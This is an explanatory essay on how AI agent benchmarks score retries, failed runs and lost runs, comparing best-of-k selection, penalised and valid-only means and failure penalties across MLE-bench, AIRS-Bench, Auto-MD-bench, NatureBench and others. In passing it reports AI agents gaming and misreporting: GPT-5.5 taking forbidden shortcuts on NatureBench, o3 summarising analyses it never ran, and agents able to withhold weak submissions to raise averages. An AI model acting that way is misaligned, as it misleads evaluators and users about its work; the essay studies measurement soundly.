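Eight attempts at MLE-bench take 192 hours of GPU time per task, so comparing them with one 24-hour attempt does not separate the benefit of retrying from the benefit of more computing time. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) addresses this by counting the total time across runs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated DeepSeek-V3 on six tasks from RE-Bench, its benchmark of AI research and development. For the one-hour result on each task, it took the better score from two 30-minute runs. It used the best of four runs for two hours, the best of eight for four hours, and so on.

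Human experts worked in eight-hour sessions. To estimate what a person could achieve in 16 hours, METR took the better of two experts' results, and for 32 hours it took the best of four. This puts an agent's many short runs and a person's long ones on the same scale of total time.

The argument for this method is that a user with eight hours wants the best result the agent can produce in that time, however the agent divides it. Some agents get stuck or stop making progress early, and restarting them uses the time better than letting them continue. METR chose 30-minute runs after a small amount of experimentation and used other run lengths for other models.

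Even when agents and humans get equal time, their scores are selected differently. At eight hours, the agent's figure is the best of 16 runs, while the human figure comes from single attempts. Selection by final score helps the agent, although the human has the advantage of working without interruption. METR left out a seventh task, predicting how the performance of larger models will scale, because of this selection effect. Agents often did well on it by picking lucky numbers, and taking the best of many runs would have rewarded that luck.

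Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two versions of their agent, each using eight GPUs for the same time. One version started every solution from scratch and submitted the one with the best validation score. The other let new solutions build on earlier ones. The restarting version beat 64.0% of human competitors on average after 24 hours and 65.2% after 72 hours. The version that built on earlier solutions beat 71.8% and 76.0%. The standard errors are about 3.5 points each, so the 24-hour difference between the versions is uncertain, but the restarting version gained almost nothing from two more days. For a strong agent, best-of-k may therefore be a poor use of a long time limit.

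### The failed runs behind a best score

A best-of-k figure conceals failed runs because only the winner counts. To see how this works with graded scores, sort an agent's n runs from worst to best. The run in position i is the best member of C(i − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) possible subsets, so its weight in the expected best of k is

C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The k − 1 worst runs have a weight of zero. The table applies this weighting to four invented agents with five runs each, and scores an invalid run as 0.

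| Scores in five runs | Best of 5 | Expected best of 2 | Valid submission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 100% |
| invalid, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 80% |
| three invalid, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 40% |
| four invalid, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 20% |

The agents have the same best-of-five score, although one of them failed four times out of five. The expected best of two distinguishes the last two agents from the others, but it is the same whether an agent failed once or never. Publishing the valid submission rate beside the best score shows all of these differences.

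The rate has to cover every run that the evaluator started, and so does n in the formulas. In the earlier example, two of five runs succeeded. If the other three had been invalid and the evaluator had dropped them, n would be 2, and pass@2 and all-2 success would both be 1.00 instead of 0.70 and 0.10. (Whether to drop invalid runs from an average is a separate dispute.)

Failed runs also use as much computing time as successful runs of the same length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. At 24 GPU hours per run, o1-preview's 16.9% medal rate comes to about 142 GPU hours per medal, and GPT-4o's 8.7% to about 276. Running o1-preview eight times on every contest takes about 563 GPU hours for each contest with at least one medal, because many of the extra medals would come from contests where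 it had already earned one.

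## Failed runs in the average: count as zero, leave out, or report both

Suppose an agent attempts a task three times. Two runs score 0.6 each, and the third produces a file the grader can't read. If the evaluator counts the failed run as zero, the agent averages 0.4. This is a penalised mean, which averages all runs and gives each invalid one a fixed low score. If the evaluator leaves the failed run out, the agent averages 0.6, which is a valid-only mean. Some evaluators publish both.

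### The case for each convention

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) counts failed runs as zero. Its 20 tasks come from published machine-learning papers, and one is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. An agent gets 24 hours on one graphics processor and no starter code, and for most tasks it must submit predictions for a test set. The researchers ran 14 agents at least ten times on each task. A run that submits nothing, or submits a file that yields no score, gets a normalised score of 0 and stays in the average. MLE-bench's medal rate treats failed runs the same way.

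An average that counts failed runs as zero covers every run, so it describes what a single run is worth to the user. It is also hard to game. If failed runs were left out, an agent could raise its average by deleting its submission whenever its validation score looked poor. When failures count as zero and no valid run can score below zero, submitting weak work never scores lower than submitting nothing.

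The argument for leaving failures out is that an invalid file is often weak evidence about the predictive model behind it. In IDA-Bench, Li and colleagues report success both among valid submissions and among all runs. They list causes of invalid files such as a column name with a wrong capital letter, probabilities where the task required yes or no, and a DeepSeek-R1 file with only the first 20 rows of its predictions. A person could repair some of these in a minute. A developer deciding whether to work on an agent's modelling or on its file-writing needs a figure for the modelling alone.

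In other invalid runs, the agent never built a model. In IDA-Bench, OpenAI's o3 ran about one piece of code per run, compared with 12 for DeepSeek-V3, and Li and colleagues found runs in which o3 summarised an analysis without having run any code. Three of o3's 25 runs produced valid submissions, so its success rate among valid submissions describes only the few runs in which it did the work.

Publishing both averages, one counting failed runs as zero and one leaving them out, shows how much of an agent's score depends on reliability and how much on quality. Auto-MD-bench (Zhou and colleagues) and *NatureBench* both do this.

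Lupidi and colleagues publish only the penalised mean, but they also report a valid submission rate, calculated for each task and then averaged over the tasks. It ranges from 5.8% to 91.0% across their agents, with an average of 55.1%. The rate helps distinguish two agents in the middle of their ranking. GPT-4o has a penalised mean of 0.178 in a scaffold that works through one line of reasoning. Devstral, a small coding model from Mistral, has 0.179 in a scaffold that searches a tree of solutions. The GPT-4o agent made valid submissions in 79.5% of runs and the Devstral agent in 50.0%. Dividing each mean by its rate gives about 0.22 and 0.36 per valid run, so the Devstral agent fails more often but scores higher when its submission is valid.

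Lupidi and colleagues think the loose connection between validity and performance is a sign that agents willing to take risks may do better. They may be right, but an agent that makes valid submissions half the time could also be making them mostly on the easier tasks, and the two averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Four agents on 15 medical tasks

Auto-MD-bench shows the difference most clearly because it publishes both averages and the scores for each task. Zhou and colleagues gave all four agents the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash, and 12 hours per run on a machine with eight processor threads and 16 GB of memory. Each agent made 45 runs, three on each of the 15 tasks. Seven tasks require survival curves, five require the probability of an event such as death in hospital, and three require hourly sepsis alarms.

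The normalised score is 0 for the sample file supplied with the task and 1 for a perfect result. Most tasks measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, and the sample file gets a raw score of 0.5 on that measure. In the table, rank 1 is best, and each rank is an average over the 15 tasks.

| Agent | Valid runs | Penalised mean | Valid-only mean | Rank, penalised | Rank, valid-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
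| Autoresearch | 45 of 45 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Codex | 45 of 45 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| AIDE | 45 of 45 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 2.93 | 3.13 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 33 of 45 | 0.355 | 0.467 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained simple models with fixed settings. These models averaged 0.487, and Codex and Autoresearch each beat them on 14 of the 15 tasks. AIDE and AI Scientist v2 score lower than the simple models on average, whether failed runs count as zero or are left out.

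How AIDE compares with AI Scientist v2 depends on how failed runs are counted. Their averages over valid runs differ by 0.007, which is negligible given that AIDE's own average had a standard deviation of 0.032 across repetitions of the task set. When failures count as zero, AIDE leads by 0.119. AIDE's rank also changes, although its own scores do not. It beats AI Scientist v2 on nine tasks when only valid runs count and on 12 when failures count as zero. On the three tasks that AIDE wins only when failures count as zero, AI Scientist v2 had better valid runs, but at least one of its three runs on each task failed.

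AI Scientist v2's failure rate also varied between repetitions. The published spread of its valid rate implies 9, 11 and 13 valid submissions in the three repetitions. Its penalised mean has a standard deviation of 0.064, twice AIDE's. Zhou and colleagues give no standard deviation for the 0.467, and one would be hard to interpret because the valid runs in each repetition cover different tasks.

Some of the benchmark's other results can only come from valid runs, including its main finding that agents can rank patients well and still report misleading probabilities. The expected calibration error measures this as the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurred. Codex and Autoresearch had errors of 0.086 and 0.075, about three times the simple models' 0.027. When the instructions for the readmission task asked for accurate probabilities as well as good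 ranking, the four agents' average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and they ranked patients as well as before.

AI Scientist v2 is the least reliable of the four agents but has the lowest calibration error, 0.072, which is calculated without its failed runs. A failed run has no probabilities to check, and counting its error as zero would treat it as perfectly calibrated, so leaving it out is the only simple option. AI Scientist v2 also kept the highest share of its original score, 63%, when sepsis models were tested at a new hospital, but that figure rests on a single valid run there.

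### How the two averages are linked

When every task has at least one valid run, a simple formula connects the penalised mean with the valid-only mean. For each task, let v be the share of runs that are valid and s the average score of those runs. With failures at zero, the average over all runs of the task is v × s. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

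penalised mean = valid rate × valid-only mean + covariance of v and s

The covariance is the average over tasks of (v − mean v) × (s − mean s). It is positive if the agent fails more often on tasks where its valid runs score low, and negative if it fails more often where they score high. If failures are unrelated to scores, the covariance is close to zero, and the penalised mean is approximately the valid-only mean multiplied by the valid rate.

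For AI Scientist v2, 33 of 45 runs were valid, a rate of 0.733. Multiplying this rate by 0.467, the mean score with failed runs left out, gives 0.342. The published penalised mean, which counts failed runs as zero, is 0.355. It is about 0.013 higher because failures fell more often on lower-scoring tasks. Normalising the published scores for each task reproduces both means and gives a covariance of 0.0125 between a task's valid rate and its mean valid score. The table groups the tasks by how many of their three runs were valid.

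| Valid runs on the task | Number of tasks | Average score of valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.34 |

Tasks with one failure score no lower than tasks with none. About four-fifths of the covariance comes from the three tasks with a single valid run. Two of these are sepsis tasks, on which AI Scientist v2 scored 0.228 and 0.124. The third is a breast-cancer survival task, on which it scored 0.670, and this task contributes in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence that the agent fails more often on tasks where it scores poorly. Predicting sepsis at a new hospital is difficult for every agent in the benchmark, and the sepsis tasks also happen to require the file that takes the most work to produce.

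The 0.467 gives each task the same weight. An evaluator could instead pool the 33 valid runs and give each run the same weight, which yields 0.484. This pooled mean multiplied by the valid rate equals the penalised mean exactly, with no covariance term, because both averages add up the same scores and only divide by different numbers of runs. (The figures of 0.22 and 0.36 for the two agents in AIRS-Bench are pooled means of this kind, provided that each task had the same number of runs.)

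Pooling the runs puts AI Scientist v2 ahead of AIDE, 0.484 to 0.474, only because it changes how much each task counts. The two sepsis tasks now count as one run each instead of as full tasks, so AI Scientist v2's average gives more weight to tasks on which it scores well. A paper that reports an "average over valid runs" therefore has to state whether it averaged over runs or over tasks.

### Why leaving runs out can favour the weaker agent

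The bias can be large enough to rank an agent above another that beats it on every task. In this invented example, each agent makes ten runs on an easy task and ten on a hard one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 10 valid, average 0.80 | 10 valid, average 0.75 |
| Hard task | 10 valid, average 0.40 | 2 valid, average 0.35 |
| Pooled valid-only mean | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Valid-only mean, equal task weights | 0.60 | 0.55 |
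| Penalised mean | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Agent B scores lower on both tasks and fails far more often, but it has the higher pooled mean because 10 of its 12 valid runs are on the easy task. Giving the tasks equal weight corrects the ranking. This requires at least one valid run on every task, so it doesn't help a benchmark that runs each task once, because any failure there removes the task from the agent's average.

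Leaving out failures would change the winner in *NatureBench*. Claude Opus 4.7 matched or beat the published result on 43 of the 90 tasks (47.8%), and GPT-5.5 did so on 40 (44.4%). All of Claude's runs were valid, but 14 of GPT-5.5's were not. Over the remaining 76 tasks, GPT-5.5's rate is 52.6%, which is higher than Claude's. In 13 of the 14 invalid runs, the judge found that GPT-5.5 took a forbidden shortcut, so a valid-only ranking would drop the tasks on which it cheated from its score. *NatureBench* avoids this by using the rate over all 90 tasks as its main result.

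On MLE-bench, leaving failed runs out instead of counting them as zero changes the size of the gaps between agents. All four models in the table use the AIDE scaffold. The last column is the medal rate divided by the valid submission rate.

| Model | Valid submissions | Medals, all runs | Medals, valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
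| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% |

o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o falls from 1.94 times over all runs to 1.29 times over valid runs because o1-preview produces valid submissions 1.51 times as often. More than half of its advantage over all runs (62% on a logarithmic scale) therefore comes from its higher rate of valid submissions. Its lead over Llama shrinks even more, from 5.6 times to 1.9 times, though the Llama figures come from only three repetitions and have large errors.

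Neither ratio shows how much better o1-preview's models are on the same contests. The last column is a pooled mean, so it gives more weight to contests on which an agent usually submits something. If GPT-4o failed mostly on contests where it had little chance of a medal anyway, its 15.8% is too high for a fair comparison, and o1-preview would lead by more than 1.29 to one on the same mix of contests. If GPT-4o's failures were spread evenly, 1.29 is about right. Readers can't tell which is true from the results Chan and colleagues print for all contests together, but they could from a count of valid runs and medals for each contest.

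Selection can also occur within a single task, where reweighting cannot remove it. For example, an agent may run out of memory only in the runs where it tries to train a very large model. The valid runs are then the ones with smaller models, and their average measures how well the agent does with those. The failed runs might have scored higher or lower if they had finished, and the data cannot show which. A valid-only mean therefore does not estimate what the agent would score if somebody fixed its crashes.

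### What zero means on different scales

Counting a failure as zero makes sense only if zero has a meaning on the scale. In Auto-MD-bench, zero is the score of the sample file. A user whose agent fails still has that file, which contains no information about individual patients, so a failed run is worth the same as an uninformative one. Zero fits the sepsis tasks less well. Their measure falls below zero when false and missed alarms do more harm than timely alarms do good, and Zhou and colleagues raise such scores to zero. A harmful alarm system then scores the same as an unreadable file, although it would be much worse for a hospital.

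On AIRS-Bench, zero depends on which agents took part. Lupidi and colleagues first convert each raw score m into

φ(m) = −log₁₀ |m − best possible score|

so that cutting the distance to a perfect score by a factor of ten always earns the same credit. They then rescale linearly, with 1 at the best published result and 0 at the worst valid score that any agent obtained in any run on that task. The run that set the worst score gets 0, the same as a run that crashed. Failing therefore costs the weakest agent nothing and costs a slightly better one very little, while a strong agent loses a great deal with each failure.

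Because the worst score is the zero point of the scale, adding an agent can change how the others compare. In a hypothetical classification task, the best published accuracy is 90%. Agent A always submits and reaches 70%, while Agent B reaches 80% but fails in three out of ten runs.

| Worst accuracy by any agent | A's average | B's valid runs | B's average, failures at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
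| 10% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

B is ahead when the worst accuracy is 50%. If a third agent then reaches only 10% accuracy, the zero point moves down and A's and B's valid runs score higher. B's failures stay at zero, so they now lower its average more, and A takes the lead. B's valid runs beat A's in both rows, so the reversal comes entirely from counting failed runs as zero.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) still uses this scale and counts failed runs as zero. In its experiment, having an agent predict which of its ideas are worth running raised the average on the 20 tasks from 0.684 to as much as 0.729. These scores can be compared with each other because all the agents in the experiment share a zero point. The 0.684 can be compared with the 0.402 of the best agent in the original paper only if both papers used the same worst scores.

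*NatureBench* scores failures as −1.0 instead of zero. Its score is the relative gap to the published result, g = (m − published) / |published|, where m is the run's result and the sign is reversed for measures where lower is better. Zero means the run matched the published result, so it would be far too generous for a failure. For a measure that can't be negative, such as accuracy, −1.0 is the lowest possible score and so a natural penalty. For an error measure, −1.0 means an error twice the published one, and g has no lower limit, so a valid run can score below a failed one. For example, an error ten times the published one scores −9.

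A few such results drag every agent's mean well below −1.0, so a failed run raises the mean. GPT-5.5 averages −3.14 over the tasks on which it had a valid score and −2.81 over all 90. Counting its 14 invalid runs moves it from third place to second, ahead of Qwen 3.7 Max, which has −3.03 over valid tasks and −2.94 over all of them. The general formula for a pooled mean and any failure value P is

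penalised mean = valid rate × valid-only mean + (1 − valid rate) × P

For GPT-5.5 that is 0.844 × (−3.14) + 0.156 × (−1.0) = −2.81. The penalty P lowers an agent's average only if it is below the agent's valid-only mean. MLRC-BENCH would have the same problem if it counted failures as zero, because a crash would then have scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's valid score of −94.7 on one of the benchmark's tasks.

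The median is less sensitive than the mean to the score assigned to failed runs. It depends only on how many results lie on each side of it, so any failure score below the median has the same effect, whether it is −1 or −100. Including failures still changes the ranking. GPT-5.5's median is +0.001 over valid tasks, the highest of the 12 agents, but −0.055 over all tasks, which puts it behind Claude Opus 4.7. *NatureBench* treats the median as a secondary summary and ranks agents by how often they match or clearly beat the published result. These rates need no penalty value because a failed run counts as unsuccessful.

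Raw error metrics have no natural value to assign to a failed run. Log loss, for example, has no upper limit. Suppose an agent gets a log loss of 0.15 in two runs on the iceberg task and fails in the third, while a rival gets 0.40 in all three. If the failure counts as 0.693, the loss from answering 50% every time, the agent averages 0.33 and wins. If it counts as 5, the agent averages 1.77 and loses. The evaluator has to convert the errors to a scale with a meaningful baseline before a penalised mean is informative.

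### When a few failures dominate the average

Even a sensible failure value can distort the result if the average gives it too much weight. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to speed up real Python libraries without breaking their tests, and divides each agent's speedup by a human expert's. If the agent submits nothing or its change breaks a test, the benchmark scores the run as if the code had stayed the same, so a failure scores 1/5 = 0.2 when the expert made the program five times faster. This is reasonable, since a user would discard a change that fails the tests and keep the old program.

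Ma and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of the ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. They chose it as the most appropriate mean for speedup ratios. It is very sensitive to small values, so they set a lower limit of 0.001 on each ratio. At that limit, one task still adds 1,000 to the sum, while a task on which the agent equals the expert adds 1. An agent that equalled the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hit the limit on one would score 498 / 1,497 = 0.33, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.998.

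Real results show the same pattern. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) recalculated the scores of eight submissions and found that the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up a third of the sum. A valid run can also have a low ratio, because a change that slows the program down can score lower than no change.

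The audit then raised the lower limit to 0.5, so that a bad task can lower an agent's score by at most as much as a good task can raise it. Six of the eight submissions changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. The new order is closer to the rankings by median ratio and by the number of tasks on which each agent beat the expert. The audit does not recommend 0.5 as the right value, but the change in first place shows that the published ranking depends on an arbitrary constant as well as on the agents.

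Dong and colleagues compared seven models on SWE-fficiency and found that the official harmonic mean put them all in one tier, while pass/fail scoring on most of the same tasks separated them into four tiers. Their own score, which also counts failed runs as zero, uses an ordinary average, so no single failure can dominate it.

### What a failed run costs the user

The right value for a failed run depends on what the user does next. In the Auto-MD-bench results, AI Scientist v2 failed in 12 of 45 runs, so if each failure is worth P, its average is 0.355 + 0.267 × P. This equals AIDE's average when P = 0.45, which is almost as much as an average valid run scores. AI Scientist v2 therefore still ranks below AIDE for a user who starts the agent once and has no fallback, whether a failure counts as zero or as something worse.

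Counting a failed run as zero assumes that the user is left with nothing, which is often too pessimistic, because the user may have a simple model ready. If each failed run instead gets the score of the simple model that Zhou and colleagues trained for the same task, AI Scientist v2 averages 0.477, about level with AIDE. The simple models alone average 0.487, so a user who has one would do better not to run either agent.

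A user who can see that a file is invalid may also rerun the agent until it produces a valid one. The expected result on each task is then the average of its valid runs, so the right figure for this user is the valid-only mean with equal task weights, 0.467. Rerunning takes more computing time. A task on which a third of runs are valid takes three attempts on average, and one on which two-thirds are valid takes 1.5. At the rates observed for AI Scientist v2, the average is 1.6 attempts per task, or about 19 hours instead of 12. These rates are rough because each task had only three runs, but the extra time is why a valid-only mean should be reported with the valid submission rate.

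Retrying works only for failures that the user can detect. Auto-MD-bench supplies a format checker, which would have caught all 12 of AI Scientist v2's invalid files. Most of GPT-5.5's invalid runs on NatureBench had ordinary-looking scores and were caught only when the judge read the logs. A user without such a judge would have kept those runs, so an average that leaves them out does not reflect that user's results.

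## Tasks with no valid run, and runs lost for other reasons

Zhou and colleagues could calculate a valid-only mean for AI Scientist v2 only because it had at least one valid run on every task. If the agent's true rate of valid runs on each task equals the observed share, about 72% of repeats of the experiment would have at least one of the 15 tasks with no valid run. Such a task has no valid scores to average, so the evaluator has to decide what to enter for it.

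A cell can also be empty because a server crashed or the model provider cut the run off. Evaluators need to decide separately how to treat those runs, because the agent may not have caused the failure.

### What to put in an empty cell

If the evaluator leaves the cell blank, an ordinary averaging function skips it, and the agent's mean covers one task fewer than its rival's. The skipped task is usually hard, so omitting it tends to raise the mean. In this invented example, 0 is the score for guessing, 1 is the best human result, and a baseline supplied with task 4 scores 0.30.

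| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Agent B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | all runs failed |

| Treatment of B's empty cell | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | 0.575 | 0.750 |
| Enter zero | 0.575 | 0.563 |
| Enter the baseline's score | 0.575 | 0.638 |
| Enter the worst valid score on the task | 0.575 | 0.613 |
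| Drop task 4 for both agents | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Average the ranks instead (1 is best) | 1.75 | 1.25 |

B scores 0.05 higher than A on each task that both agents completed, but leaving B's blank cell out of its average widens its lead to 0.175. A comes out ahead only if the blank is scored as zero.

A fixed penalty has the advantage of not depending on which other agents took part. *iML* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes machine-learning code, gives 0 to any run that crashes, times out or leaves an invalid file. However, it uses accuracy and similar measures without rescaling them, so on a yes-or-no task with equal classes, guessing scores 0.5 and failing scores 0. If trained models score 0.7 to 0.9 on that task, one failure changes the average far more than any difference between those models does.

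A zero in a table of raw results can also be mistaken for a measurement. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training small language models to do machine-learning research, lists one untrained model at 0.000 ± 0.000 on a task where the trained version scored 41.2. The table also gives the number of valid runs, 0 out of 3, so readers can tell that the zero is not a measured score. Without that count, 0.000 would look like a perfect result if the metric were a loss.

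Entering the baseline's score for a task with no valid run makes sense when the user would fall back on the baseline. In the example, though, B gets 0.30 for submitting nothing and A gets 0.20 for a valid submission, so an agent could gain by withholding weak submissions. Dong and colleagues avoid this by raising every score below the baseline to the baseline. A's average then rises to 0.600, still behind B's 0.638. Under this rule, an agent loses very little by failing a task where the baseline is already good.

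AIRS-Bench gives a failed run the worst valid score that any agent obtained on the task, which is also the zero point of its scale. On a very hard task, this can hide a real achievement. If only one run by one agent produced a valid submission, its score is both the worst and the best, so Lupidi and colleagues' formula gives it 0, the same as every failed run.

Restricting the comparison to tasks that both agents completed puts them on equal terms, but it ignores failures and leaves few tasks to compare when one agent is unreliable. The weakest agent in AIRS-Bench made valid submissions in 5.8% of its runs. If its successes were spread evenly across tasks, all ten runs would fail on about 55% of them, leaving only about nine of the 20 tasks. With more than two agents, each pair may be compared on a different set of tasks, so the pairwise results may not fit into a single ranking.

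Ranks place a failure last without anyone having to choose a score for it. But they discard the size of every difference, so a poor valid submission beats a failure by as much as an excellent one does. Lupidi and colleagues also rate their agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess. They treat each task as a game between each pair of agents and count two failures as a tie. The GPT-4o and Devstral agents with almost the same penalised mean get Elo ratings of 978 and 908. The GPT-4o agent submits valid files far more often, and its 70-point lead means it would be expected to win about 60% of games between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

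MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine-learning tasks, uses performance profiles instead. For any factor τ, an agent's profile gives the share of tasks on which its result is within a factor τ of the best agent's. The area under this curve is the agent's overall score. An agent with no valid run on a task, or none that beats the supplied baseline, gets a ratio 1.05 times the baseline's. If the best agent is 90% accurate and the baseline 50%, the baseline's ratio is 90 / 50 = 1.8, so the failed agent gets 1.89, as if it had been about 48% accurate. If the baseline is 85% accurate, the failed agent gets 1.11, close to the best agent's 1.

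MLGym's rule always ranks a failure below every agent that beat the baseline. It treats a weak valid submission the same as no submission, and the penalty depends on how much the best agent improves on the baseline. Qiang and colleagues use the same kind of profile for MLE-Dojo but place a model without a valid score relative to the lowest valid score on the task. On their tabular tasks, DeepSeek-R1 has the second-highest HumanRank of eight models but the smallest area under its profile. Failures may partly explain this, since DeepSeek-R1's code failed relatively often, but the profile also depends on ratios of raw scores, which don't affect HumanRank.

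If a usable baseline exists, using its score together with a floor is the easiest of these remedies to defend. The resulting value has a practical meaning and doesn't change when another agent is added to the comparison, and an agent gains nothing by withholding a weak submission. The number of valid runs still has to be reported next to the score.

### What a row of failures shows

If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures, as a one-sided 95% bound:

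p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | The true success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

An agent that failed three times out of three might still succeed in more than half of its runs. Lowering the upper bound on its success rate to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which would use 1,416 GPU hours for full-length runs of one MLE-bench task.

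Even if one agent succeeds in all three of its runs and another in none, the difference could be due to chance. If the two were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would belong to the same agent one time in ten. With five runs each, an equally complete split would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times.

The bound applies to a task that the evaluator picked before seeing the results, not to a list of tasks picked because every run on them failed. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of 75 tasks and attempts each one three times. It will fail all three attempts on about 26 tasks. Pooling the 78 failed runs on those tasks and applying the formula would put the success rate below 4%, although the true rate is 30%.

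The formula also assumes that each run fails for its own reasons. If the task itself is broken, every run fails, and further runs only make the agent look worse. An evaluator can rule this out by grading a solution known to work. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this for 110 tasks in which an agent adds a missing feature to a video game. On 43 of the tasks, all 11 agents failed, but the reference solution for every task passed the same hidden tests in two separate gradings. Across all the tasks, two gradings at first failed on one test that is sensitive to machine load, then passed when the researchers repeated them on an idle machine. A busy machine could have made an agent's correct solution fail in the same way.

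### Rerun, exclude or count

La and colleagues reran attempts lost to infrastructure faults or a model provider's usage limits, and graded all other attempts as they stood at the end. The argument for rerunning is that a server crash provides no information about the agent, and a new run avoids an empty cell in the results table. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark on particle-physics software, applies this principle strictly by including a model in the results only when it has a usable record for all 31 tasks. It still counts a malformed file from a completed call as a failure.

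The number of reruns can be large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents speed up whole programs, accounts for every run by its eight main agents on 32 tasks.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Model provider failed after all retries | 215 |
| Cancelled because of infrastructure | 108 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Error of unknown cause | 4 |
| Grader's result missing or grader at fault | 4 |
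| Usable, but not among the three most recent | 65 |

About 30% of these 1,182 runs ended in one of the five kinds of fault. When so many runs are lost, the rule for handling them can affect the results more than the difference between two agents does.

Excluding lost runs is cheaper than repeating them. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, excludes runs that fail because of the provider or the system from both the numerator and the denominator. A few tasks therefore have fewer than the planned eight runs for a given model, and comparisons between two models cover 156 to 160 tasks, depending on the pair. Runs that fail because of the model, for example by using up the step budget without submitting, count as zero.

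Excluding lost runs has little effect when few are lost. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments. The 11 missing runs could shift an overall success rate by about half a percentage point at most. By contrast, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, filtered out roughly 27% of trials as infrastructure failures before analysing why agents fail. If an agent passed half of the remaining 73%, its success rate over all trials could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%, and would be 50% only if it would also have passed half of the lost trials.

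Runs lost to provider errors may not be a random sample of all runs. If each call to the provider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the run, a run with 100 calls is lost about 10% of the time and a run with 1,000 calls about 63% of the time. Excluding lost runs therefore removes mostly long runs, which are likely to be those on the hardest tasks.

The third option is to count a lost run as a failure. This requires no judgement about the cause, and users run into outages and refusals too. In FrontierCS 2, the provider refused two of Gemini 4 Argon's 48 runs before the agent had made a final submission. Mang and colleagues counted both as failures, like every other run without a passing submission, which lowered the agent's score by at most 4.2 percentage points. *From Evidence to Action* also counts unscored runs as unsuccessful when it compares scaffolds in pairs.

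On the MLE-bench leaderboard, Chan and colleagues likewise fill in a team's missing runs with failing scores. In the table with entries up to February 2026, five of the 26 rows are marked as padded in this way. One of them is PiEvolve's 24-hour entry, which ties with MLEvolve at 61.33%. MLEvolve's score includes no padding, so PiEvolve did better on the runs it submitted. With three repetitions of 75 tasks, each missing run lowers the score by at most 0.44 points.

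OpenAI can't check why an outside team's run is missing, so if the leaderboard averaged only the runs it received, a team could improve its score by leaving out the bad ones. Padding prevents this, though it is harsh on a team whose server failed. Evaluators who run the agents themselves and keep the logs have less reason to pad.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026), which tests whether written instructions help agents, reruns or flags infrastructure failures and never counts them against the model. If the failures persist, it reports the result as "not comparable". This is less misleading than averaging the remaining runs, though it again leaves an empty cell.

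### Memory, time, packages and refusals

All these rules depend on separating the agent's failures from failures with other causes, and some cases are hard to assign. *Accelerate Bench* scores a run that exhausts the machine's memory as the agent's failure. This is reasonable for machine-learning engineering, where choosing a model that fits in memory is part of the job and every agent has the same limit. But the benchmark identifies these runs by exit code 137, which means that the operating system killed the process, and the system may also do this because another job on the same machine took the memory. A log of the run's own memory use would distinguish the two cases.

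Reaching the time limit is also the agent's responsibility, provided the time counted was spent on the agent's work. *iML* gives a timed-out run zero, while La and colleagues grade whatever the agent has produced. Grading is fairer when usable work exists. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed, and an automatic zero would have counted those passes as failures. On a Kaggle task, for example, an agent may have saved a valid file after 20 minutes and still be improving it at the deadline, and the user can keep that file.

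"Timeout" can also mean a single request that the provider never answered. *HEPToolBench* excludes and repeats those. If a slow provider uses up an agent's 24 hours without failing outright, the run looks like an ordinary timeout, and only a record of the waiting time shows otherwise. Evaluators can stop the clock while the agent waits, but then they no longer measure how long a user would wait.

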